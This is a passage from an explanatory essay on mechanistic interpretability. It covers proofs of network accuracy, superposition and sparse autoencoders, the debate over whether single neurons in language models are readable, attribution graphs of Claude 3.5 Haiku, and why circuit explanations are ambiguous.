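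Stander and colleagues tested their explanation by changing parts of the network and observing the effects, which seemed to fit. Wu and colleagues ran the same tests on a network where they knew the explanation could not hold, and got results in the same direction. Such tests can refute an explanation, but an explanation that passes them is less well supported than it appears.

### Scoring an explanation by a proof

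In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proposed a stricter test, which is to use an explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some percentage. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding, but makes the proof as long as possible. Proving that the accuracy is at least zero takes one line. A good explanation should allow a proof that is much shorter than checking every input and still guarantees a high accuracy. Anyone writing such a proof has to assume the worst about every part of the network that the explanation leaves out, so a vague explanation scores badly.

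They tried this on 151 small networks that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks have attention but no neurons of the kind described above. They give larger numbers more attention and copy the number that gets the most. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so if the input includes 40 and 41, the 41 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the 40.

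There are about 17 million possible inputs. Checking them all takes roughly 140 trillion arithmetic operations and shows that the networks are right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. A shorter proof uses the network's structure to show that checking only inputs with at most three different numbers is enough. It takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95 per cent. A proof that uses the full explanation takes about 2 million operations but guarantees only 70 per cent.

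Much of this loss comes from small, patternless leftovers in the weights. In practice these mostly cancel out. But unless someone can prove that they are independent, the proof has to allow for all of them adding up. Gross and colleagues call this compounding structureless noise, and suspect that there is often no short explanation for why it doesn't build up from layer to layer. They suggest that researchers might have to settle for arguments about what typically happens.

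Yip and colleagues had the same difficulty with modular addition. Their proof bounds the neurons' error without running every input, in time proportional to the number of weights. The bound is meaningful but loose, since it guarantees an error of at most 48 to 70 per cent for the network's four main frequencies, when the true error is 3 to 5 per cent.

For permutations, Wu and colleagues' proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of their 100 networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. On inspection, many of these failures departed from their explanation, for example by lacking some of the neurons it requires, so the low guarantees had correctly identified the networks they did not understand. A proof based on Stander and colleagues' classes guaranteed nothing for any network. Wu and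 colleagues admit that they may have made overly pessimistic assumptions in turning that idea into a proof, so this result is weaker evidence against the classes than it seems.

The method does not yet work for complete language models, even small ones. Until recently, people had to devise a proof by hand for each network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to construct one automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into simpler components. When the paper tested this on a language model with 33 million weights that writes short stories, the error terms were small enough for a meaningful guarantee within some single layers, but not for the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves claims about internal mechanisms of larger pretrained transformers, but each proof covers only small changes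 to one input.

### Why this network could be explained

Modular addition is an unusually symmetric task. Adding 1 to one input and subtracting 1 from the other never changes the answer. Patterns with this kind of symmetry are simplest when written as waves, so a Fourier transform made the weights readable. For most tasks, nobody knows of a transform that would do the same.

Nanda and colleagues also knew the right answer to every sum, and the identities they found are in school textbooks. If the network had used unfamiliar mathematics, its method would have been much harder to recognise. The permutation networks rely on less familiar mathematics, and they took several attempts to explain. The analysis took a great deal of manual work even for a network with one layer and one task.

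The network had only 12,769 possible inputs, so the researchers could calculate its scores for all of them and check their account against every one. By contrast, a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 text pieces has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs that are ten pieces long.

A network trained on a simple task may not contain a short method. Power and colleagues also trained networks on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97. These never generalised within the time allowed, even with 95 per cent of the table to learn from, and had in effect memorised their examples. A researcher who took one of them apart would probably find something closer to the coin-toss box than to a clock, although the task has a one-line formula.

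## Large language models: can the single parts be read?

Anyone who has a language model's weights can inspect it as freely as Nanda and colleagues inspected their small network. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies artificial networks, compares this access with what neuroscientists have. Researchers can record how every artificial neuron responds to millions of inputs, without noise, and return to the same neurons the next day. They know the strength and sign of every connection, which the worm's wiring diagram left out. They can switch off any neuron, set it to any value or change any connection, as often as they like. Colleagues elsewhere can study an identical copy, whereas neuroscientists have to pool data from animals that differ.

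They can also create inputs for a particular neuron. For image networks, a program can start with random noise and adjust the picture step by step to make that neuron respond more strongly. If a complete dog's head appears, the neuron is probably responding to the whole head and not just to an ear or a patch of fur. Neuroscientists have tried something similar using an artificial network as a model of real cells, but they can't easily be sure that the real cells respond to the same things.

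Researchers have full access to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, but the network is large. It has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in all, which form about 105 billion pairs. Researchers would therefore like to give each neuron a short description, such as "responds to the names of ships", and work with the descriptions instead of the numbers.

### What one neuron contributes

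A transformer processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer adds to the numbers in this list, and the model calculates its prediction from the final version.

A neuron computes its activation from the current list of numbers in the residual stream. It then multiplies the activation by a fixed vector of the same length and adds the result to the list. If the vector begins with 0.2 and −0.1 and the activation is 3, the neuron adds 0.6 to the first number in the list and subtracts 0.3 from the second.

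Researchers can describe a neuron by which texts make it fire or by how its vector affects the model's predictions. Early work mostly used the first method.

### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

Some neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, seemed to have no single description. The best-known example, in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

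*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which people observe, from superposition, a hypothesis that might explain it. According to the hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

Suppose a network has four neurons and represents each concept by switching on two of them. There are six possible pairs, so it can represent six concepts. Each neuron belongs to three pairs, so someone who studied it alone would see it respond to three unrelated things. The code works well if only one concept is present at a time. But if the concept for neurons 1 and 2 is present along with the concept for neurons 3 and 4, all four neurons are on. The concept for neurons 1 and 3 together with the concept for neurons 2 and 4 would produce the same pattern.

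Superposition is therefore useful only when concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Most concepts are sparse; a sentence about a lighthouse, for example, seldom also concerns tax law. Superposition could let a network represent far more concepts than it has neurons. If each concept uses five of 100 neurons, there are about 75 million possible combinations, although the network would have to avoid those that overlap too much.

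Bricken and colleagues first tried to train networks in which superposition could not occur, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, they describe a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, in which the next token should be A, B, C or D. If the neuron fires only in the first situation, the network can predict A with certainty there, but otherwise it has to split its probability evenly among three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for both, even without superposition.

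### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken and colleagues could not prevent the mixing, so they tried to undo it with a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. They applied it to a language model with one layer of 512 neurons.

They ran text through the model and collected 8 billion samples of its activations. Each sample is a list x of 512 numbers, one per neuron. The autoencoder approximates it by a sum:

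x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, a list of 512 numbers giving the relative amounts that one feature contributes to each neuron. Each f is the strength of that feature in this sample, and b is a constant baseline. To calculate each f, the autoencoder subtracts b from x, takes a weighted sum of the result, adds a constant and replaces any negative total with zero.

Training adjusts the weights and directions to reduce both the squared difference between x and the approximation and a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. The penalty keeps most strengths at zero. Researchers then look at the texts in which a feature is strongest and try to name it.

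The four-neuron network shows why the penalty helps. For the concept that uses the first two neurons, x is (1, 1, 0, 0). Two features that each copied one neuron would need strengths of 1 and 1, a total of 2. Every direction has length 1, so a single feature that points equally along both neurons needs a strength of only 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower for the single feature, which matches the concept.

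But the penalty also causes an error. If we weight it by 0.2, the combined total is lowest at a strength of 1.31 instead of 1.41, and the approximation is (0.93, 0.93, 0, 0). Newer designs reduce this shrinkage. Some of the error also comes from concepts too rare for the autoencoder to have learned a feature for. The model uses what the autoencoder fails to reproduce, so these errors matter. When OpenAI replaced activations in GPT-4 with an autoencoder's approximation in 2024, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

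This leftover is a clear case of missing methods. Anyone can calculate it exactly by subtracting the approximation from the activations, but it comes with no description.

Researchers also choose the number of features. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features and studied one with 4,096 in detail. They took no position on whether a model is really composed of such features or the features are just a convenient description. Finding the best sparse combination of features exactly is NP-hard, like finding the ground state of a three-dimensional spin glass. Bricken and colleagues chose a weaker method, partly because a language model cannot be solving NP-hard problems at every layer, so a stronger method might find features that the model has no way to use.

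### The return to neurons

By 2026 some researchers had begun to doubt that the second network was necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that explanations built from neurons need no more parts than explanations built from sparse autoencoder features. That October, Cammarata brought the doubt to a wide audience with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay presented as a working hypothesis. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, and had helped to establish the view that the essay argues against.

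Much of the essay reinterprets the old evidence from image networks. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata now explains the neuron for cats and cars as responding to a V shape found in both. In another classic example, which Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature across several unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron recovers the car from that combination, and knows of no other published example of such a circuit.

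Retraining also provides new evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were interpretable. Cammarata finds that 99 to 100 per cent are interpretable in a version with ordinary improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes are also interpretable. The smaller ones have coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general instead of several for different types of car. This is stronger evidence than the reinterpretations, because under superposition we would expect a network short of neurons to combine unrelated concepts.

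Even so, not every network can be read neuron by neuron. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, another early image network, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. This may be another effect of an old architecture.

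### Ninety per cent of what?

For language models, Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. In this model, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add its vector or subtract it. Cammarata counts the two signs separately and calls them poles. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

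Earlier results were very different. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model scored 0 out of 14, which meant that the rater could not suggest what it did. In the same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. The models, the tools and the idea of what counts as one job have all changed since then.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns to respond to things related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would probably have called its triggers unrelated. Its history makes them look reasonable, but a chain of small steps can connect almost any two concepts, so the explanation is most convincing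 for neurons that researchers have followed through training, as Cammarata did with some.

The estimate also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Suppose, for illustration, that its activation is 10 for the Titanic, 4 for other voyages and 1 for steam engines. An auditor who ignores activations below half the maximum finds one job, but would find three with a cutoff of a twentieth. Looking at the top 3 per cent of activations might also give three, because so little text is about the Titanic that weaker activations would be included.

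*Neurons Speak in Ranges* found this kind of pattern in several language models. Even neurons that responded strongly to one concept also responded to others, but the concepts tended to produce different ranges of activation with little overlap. Two researchers could agree on every measurement of such a neuron and still describe it differently, one as having a main function and the other as polysemantic.

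Cammarata acknowledges this, and included a single percentage only because early reviewers wanted one. The figure depends on whether related idioms in two languages count as one job. Mistakes by the auditing tools also affect it. One tool reported unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron because it looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted.

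Other criteria give far less encouraging results. *Darkness Visible* (2026) examined a whole layer of a language model and identified 27 neurons that a person could read individually, which help route the computation. It classed about 3,040 others as entangled.

### Testing written descriptions

A description is more credible if someone can use it to predict what the neuron will do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to Cammarata's essay, tested this on another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts, and a small component called the router chooses a few experts for each token. A further group, the shared expert, is always on.

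The team first tested how many activations matter. For each token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. The model's loss on text rose by only 2.9 per cent. This result is useful because strong activations are easier to describe than weak ones. But a small average rise could still hide large errors on a few unusual passages.

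AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. In one test, a second AI model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a given text. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.

Random text makes this test fairly easy to pass. If a neuron responds to Colorado, the description "places in the western United States" is too broad, but it would still do well because few random passages mention any such place. *NeuronScope* (2026) criticises earlier methods for forcing a single description on each neuron, which produced generalisations that missed the neuron's specific patterns.

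Simulation is a harder test, because a description that gets the topic right but the activation strengths wrong would do less well. The team switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its activations with values that an AI model had guessed from the description. In passages where the neuron was strongly active, the guesses undid 73 per cent of the damage that replacing activations could undo. The remaining 27 per cent roughly measures what these short descriptions leave out.

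Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's strong activations into "modes" according to which other neurons cause them and which use the result. Two texts that look dissimilar to a person can belong to the same mode if the model processes them in the same way. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one with far greater effects than the others, but some were polysemantic even by this standard.

### Which neurons and which model

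As inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the figure of 92.2 per cent leaves out the model's shared expert, from which Tigges and colleagues removed nothing. If we include the shared expert's neurons, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 7.8 per cent. Ranking all the active neurons together, instead of separately in each layer's chosen experts, reduces the share needed for the same rise in loss to 12 per cent.

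Models without experts need to keep a larger share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed per token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, although the number of neurons needed rose.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron might respond both to semicolons in code and to the names of rivers, but if the router sends its expert only code, nobody will see it respond to a river. To check for this effect, inneratom-ai took two other mixture-of-experts models and grouped the same tokens by similarity, using a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups as within the router's, so much of their apparent selectivity came from how the tokens were grouped.

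The descriptions can still be true. In the actual model the imaginary neuron never receives the names of rivers, so "responds to semicolons" correctly describes what it does there. But the router would be partly responsible for that behaviour, so an explanation of the model would have to include it. It is also unclear how much this affects Tigges and colleagues' results. inneratom-ai had not yet run the check on their model, in which the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Cammarata found dense models (those without experts) and mixture-of-experts models roughly similar. The 90 per cent estimate comes from Qwen3-32B, which is a dense model.

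### Which text the researchers examined

Every description also generalises from a sample of text. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that this matters because people want to explain and anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The post calls for tests on gibberish, patterns a model has to learn from the prompt, the instructions companies give their models, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). A neuron that responds only to ships on ordinary web pages could have a second role in a jailbreak.

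Researchers can calculate how every neuron responds to any text, but there are far too many texts to try them all, so they need a way to find the surprising ones.

Tigges and colleagues used descriptions of particular neurons to write text that would activate them. The neurons fired more strongly than they had anywhere in a sample of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that the descriptions capture something real. But text written from a description is likely to confirm it. A better way to find an unknown second role would be to search for strong activations without starting from the description, as image researchers do when they start from random noise.

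### What a neuron adds to the prediction

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at how neurons affect the model's output. One neuron in a version of Llama-3.1-8B responds to text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to text about the fourth Gospel, which tradition attributes to John. An automatic description of when the neuron fires did not explain the connection, but in both cases the neuron makes "John" a more likely next token.

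Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They counted occasions, whereas Cammarata counted poles, so their figure is not directly comparable with Cammarata's 90 per cent, and it does not mean that 99 per cent of neurons have only one function. The John neuron passes their test because it contributes one concept, but someone who looked only at the texts that activate it could reasonably call it polysemantic.

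The result also depends on how they read a neuron's output. They used the J-lens, an Anthropic tool that estimates how changes at an intermediate layer affect what the model later produces. It averages these effects over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some of these positions are very noisy and distort the average. The noise could make one concept look like two, or hide a second concept.

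A more basic doubt is whether a fixed vector has a fixed meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that pushed a language model towards four different tasks, depending on the vector's strength. In another experiment, two vectors each produced their own task when applied separately but an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so ordinary neurons may not behave this way. But the experiments show that increasing a vector's strength can change the kind of effect it has on later layers, as well as the size.

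Shone and Dunlap did find that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model when they moved it to other layers. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they tried using neurons for practical tasks. Neurons chosen for their meaning generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Such neurons changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

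### What readable neurons would settle

The evidence favours Cammarata's narrow claim that most neurons in recent language models have a useful short description. Researchers using different models and methods have reached similar conclusions, and the descriptions predict activations that were not used to write them. The exact percentages are much less certain.

If this holds up, researchers will know how to name the variables in a language model's calculations, and could do so using the model's own neurons, without the unexplained leftover of a sparse autoencoder. They would still have to work out what the model does with those variables, just as a programmer who recovers the variable names that a compiler removed still has to work out what the program does. In the coin-toss box from the first section, labeling every switch accurately would not shorten the table.

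The connections between neurons may be hard to read even if the neurons are not. Llama-3.1-8B's 459,000 neurons all write to a residual stream of only 4,096 numbers, so their vectors have to overlap. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain that this overlap can create large apparent connections between parts that are never active together. Someone reading the weights could mistake such a connection for part of a mechanism.

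This also helps reconcile Cammarata's optimism with some of the criticism. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of leading models' inner workings, according to *Media Monitor*. Both estimates could be roughly right, because a researcher can know what most of the neurons respond to without knowing how they produce an answer together. Researchers have also made some progress on how neurons work together. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found small groups of neurons that accounted for at least one layer's contribution to the prediction on 10.3 per cent of new prompts.

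## Large language models: do readable parts explain the whole?

Even with a good description of every neuron, explaining a language model's prediction would involve a great many neurons at once. inneratom-ai estimated how many for 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights, by keeping only the most active neurons for each token and allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss as in Tigges and colleagues' test.

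Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the number needed still rose because they had so many more. The largest Gemma 3 had 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. The table shows the results for the four families of dense models.

| Model family | Weights | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
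| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token form about 41 billion pairs, but that number probably overstates the difficulty. The strongest activations aren't always the most influential, so a better way of choosing neurons might need fewer of them. Much of the activity is also routine. When a model adds two numbers, for example, many of its active parts represent only that the text is about numbers, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The comparison between model sizes is also rough. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9 per cent rise is a smaller absolute increase for them.

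### Tracing one answer

Nobody can follow that many neurons by hand, so researchers look for circuits. A circuit is a set of connected parts, preferably a small one, that accounts for one behaviour. In March 2025 Anthropic introduced the attribution graph, a way to look for circuits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works, and Lindsey and colleagues used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released in October 2024.

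Each graph covers one prompt and one predicted token. The researchers first train a substitute for the model's neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. It takes the residual stream at one layer and predicts what the neurons in that layer and later ones will add to the stream, whereas a sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations. As with an autoencoder, training penalises active features, so only about a hundred are active for each token. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

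In a smaller test model, the largest transcoder chose the same next token as the neurons on only half of the test prompts, which excluded easily predicted tokens. To correct such mismatches, the researchers calculate the difference between the transcoder's output and the neurons' output for each prompt they study, and add it back as an error term. They also record how the attention step mixed information between tokens, and hold that fixed. The corrected model then gives exactly the same answer as the original. This match is no evidence that the features are right, because even useless features would produce it with large enough error terms.

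With all this fixed, each feature's input is a sum in which every earlier feature contributes its activation times a weight. Suppose that two earlier features have activations of 2 and 1 and weights of 0.6 and 0.5, and that an error term contributes −0.3. The input is then (2 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.5) − 0.3 = 1.4. The graph shows each contribution as an arrow. Anyone tracing the arrows backwards has to stop at an error term, because the graph doesn't show what produced the error.

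Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the graph, keeping the features and arrows that most affect the answer. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the features, with only a 20 per cent drop in how much of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows can remain, so the researchers group features with similar roles by hand.

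Finally, Lindsey and colleagues test the graph on the original model. They suppress one group of features, often by setting each to the negative of its normal value, and check whether the other groups and the model's answer change as the graph predicts. They named and grouped the features before seeing these results, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the outcome.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

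In Ameisen and colleagues' graph, the model answers the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with 95 by using several paths at once. One path computes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Another path estimates the size of the sum, leading from features for numbers near 30 and near 59 to a feature for sums around 92. A sum that is around 92 and ends in 5 is 95. This method is very different from the clock-hand method used by the small network that adds modulo 113.

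The model needs the combination features because no feature can recognise a sum in one step. Like a neuron, a feature adds up its inputs and becomes active only if the total is high enough. Suppose one feature were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Each total consists of an amount for the first number and an amount for the second. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four amounts, so the two pairs of totals add up to the same amount. At least one of the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must then also be high enough, so the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6.

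The researchers then suppressed the features for the 6. The last-digit path collapsed, the rough-size path stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed that the paths are separate, but it was not precise enough to predict what the model does when one of them fails.

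### How much a graph explains

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even the successes they published capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their most consistent finding was that the model is complicated even when the task is fairly simple. A faithful description apparently requires an overwhelmingly large graph, and accounts short enough for people to read nearly always leave something out.

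Among other things, the graph leaves out why attention moved information from one token to another, though it includes the information itself. The tests are also less independent of the graph than they seem. When the researchers suppress a feature, they hold everything up to a chosen layer at calculated values, so some effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer, which the method does not guarantee will agree with the graph.

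Using the model's own neurons would remove one of these weaknesses, because there would be no transcoder error to add back. Ameisen and colleagues mention neurons as an alternative that can still give useful insights. inneratom-ai credits Transluce, an AI research organisation, with showing in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse (having few parts) and faithful (still reproducing the behaviour). In related work, Arora and colleagues compare neurons with autoencoder features. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) searches for circuits down to single neurons. It finds that when coarser methods mark a large component as important, many of the neurons inside it are irrelevant to the task.

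### Several explanations for one network

A circuit that reproduces a behaviour may not be the only one that does. Consider a network that should answer 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. It has four neurons:

- U outputs the first input minus the second, or zero if that is negative.
- V outputs the second input minus the first, or zero if that is negative.
- P outputs the sum of the inputs.
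- Q outputs the amount by which the sum exceeds 1, or zero if it doesn't.

The network calculates the score U + V + P − 2Q and answers 1 if the score is above 0.5.

| Inputs | U | V | P | Q | Full score | U + V only | P − 2Q only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

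The network gets every answer right with only U and V, or with only P and Q. A researcher who kept U and V would conclude that it checks whether one input is larger than the other, while one who kept P and Q would conclude that it checks for at least one 1 but not two. Ablating one neuron at a time is also misleading. Switching off U, V or P changes no answer, but switching off Q makes the network wrong when both inputs are 1. Q therefore looks like the only essential neuron, although U and V alone are enough to get every answer right.

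The two explanations agree on all four original inputs, but they can disagree on new ones. For an input of 2 and 1, U and V alone give a score of 1, P and Q alone give −1, and the full network gives 0. Someone relying on the first explanation would therefore predict the wrong answer.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in trained networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on the same task. It was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, but this was ambiguous too. In the example above, P can be an OR gate if we count both 1 and 2 as "true", or an AND gate if we count only 2, and both readings are consistent with the rest of the network. The 85 circuits had an average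 of 536 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms and searching for places where the network might be carrying them out. A place counted as a match only if changing an intermediate value there affected the network's answer exactly as changing the corresponding value would in the algorithm. Despite this demanding test, they found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

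The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median network had 38 circuit explanations. With five, it had 910,000, even though the researchers excluded the least sparse circuits to make the search feasible. None of the networks had exactly one explanation, and choosing the simplest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one.

How far this applies to language models is uncertain. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on up to four logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, which might also reduce the number of explanations. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The first layers were too large to search, so nobody knows how many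 circuits the whole network has.

Claude 3.5 Haiku has parallel mechanisms. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answers Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin, and when they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model works in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. But their graph of the model's computation also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so part of the computation skips the Texas step. Lindsey and colleagues report that they found several parallel paths for nearly every prompt they investigated.

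In such cases, the correct explanation may be that the network uses both mechanisms. Much of the ambiguity in the four-neuron example comes from asking for the smallest part of the network that works. An account of what every neuron contributes has to include both mechanisms, which makes it longer. We may therefore have to choose between a compact explanation and a unique one. Unlike with the crab and lobster circuits, an extra recording would not help, because the researchers already know every number in the network.

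### Explanations of random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If someone tests 100 patterns in random noise and accepts each one with less than a 5 per cent probability of arising by chance, about five will pass.

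*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration using BERT, an early Google language model, with its weights set at random. A random network has learned nothing, so it cannot have a mechanism for recognising opinions. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for patterns in its activations that matched whether the review was positive. Several correlations passed the usual threshold. A probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activations, also separated positive from negative reviews better than chance.

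The usual correction for multiple tests removes the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because it reflects real information. A random network still turns "awful" and "superb" into different numbers, and the probe can learn which numbers go with which kind of review. But the probe, not the network, learned to recognise opinions, so someone who ran the probe only on a trained model might wrongly credit the model with that ability.

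The paper lists similar failures of many other methods. Sparse autoencoders find interpretable-looking features in random transformers. Méloux and colleagues found circuits in random networks, and other researchers have matched algorithms to random networks using tests that change internal values. Explanations of trained networks may still be right, but if a method would have produced an explanation whatever the weights were, producing one is not evidence that the explanation is right.

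The obvious remedy is to run each method on a randomised copy of the network and count only what exceeds that result. AI researchers have an advantage in this, because neuroscientists can't easily make a randomised copy of a brain. For probes, the comparison eliminated some false discoveries and made others look much smaller. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this comparison a low bar, because it doesn't help to choose between explanations that all fit the trained network.

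The paper recommends that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, then measure how well it answers them. An account of the Dallas prompt, for example, might have to predict what happens when someone suppresses any group of features. Two accounts that answer all the chosen questions equally well would be equally good for that purpose, even if they describe different mechanisms. This approach is reasonable if people want to predict or control a model. It is less satisfying if they want to know what the model actually does, and it only works if they can list the important questions in advance.

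### From one prompt to a general claim

An attribution graph also applies only to its own prompt. The error terms and the attention pattern come from that prompt and change when the text does. Ameisen and colleagues compare the method to approximating a curve near one point. The approximation can be good near that point and bad further away.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for the rhyming word "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line. Suppressing them made the model end the line with "habit" instead. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may have no features for the planned words. The graphs can't distinguish these possibilities, so they don't support a general claim about how often the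 model plans, and collecting more of them would not fully solve this problem.

A more direct approach is to read the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried this, but so many features share the residual stream that strong connections appear between features that are never active together. When they listed the strongest connections of a feature that predicts the names of games, many made no sense.

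Many more of the strongest connections made sense after the researchers multiplied each weight by the first feature's typical activation when the second feature is active. Suppose a feature for chess has a weight of 5 to a feature for tax law, but the two are never active together. The adjusted connection is 5 × 0 = 0. If the chess feature's weight to a feature for game names is only 0.5, but its typical activation when that feature is active is 4, the adjusted connection is 0.5 × 4 = 2. The adjustment depends on which texts the researchers sampled, so it could hide a connection that matters only in unusual texts, such as jailbreaks.

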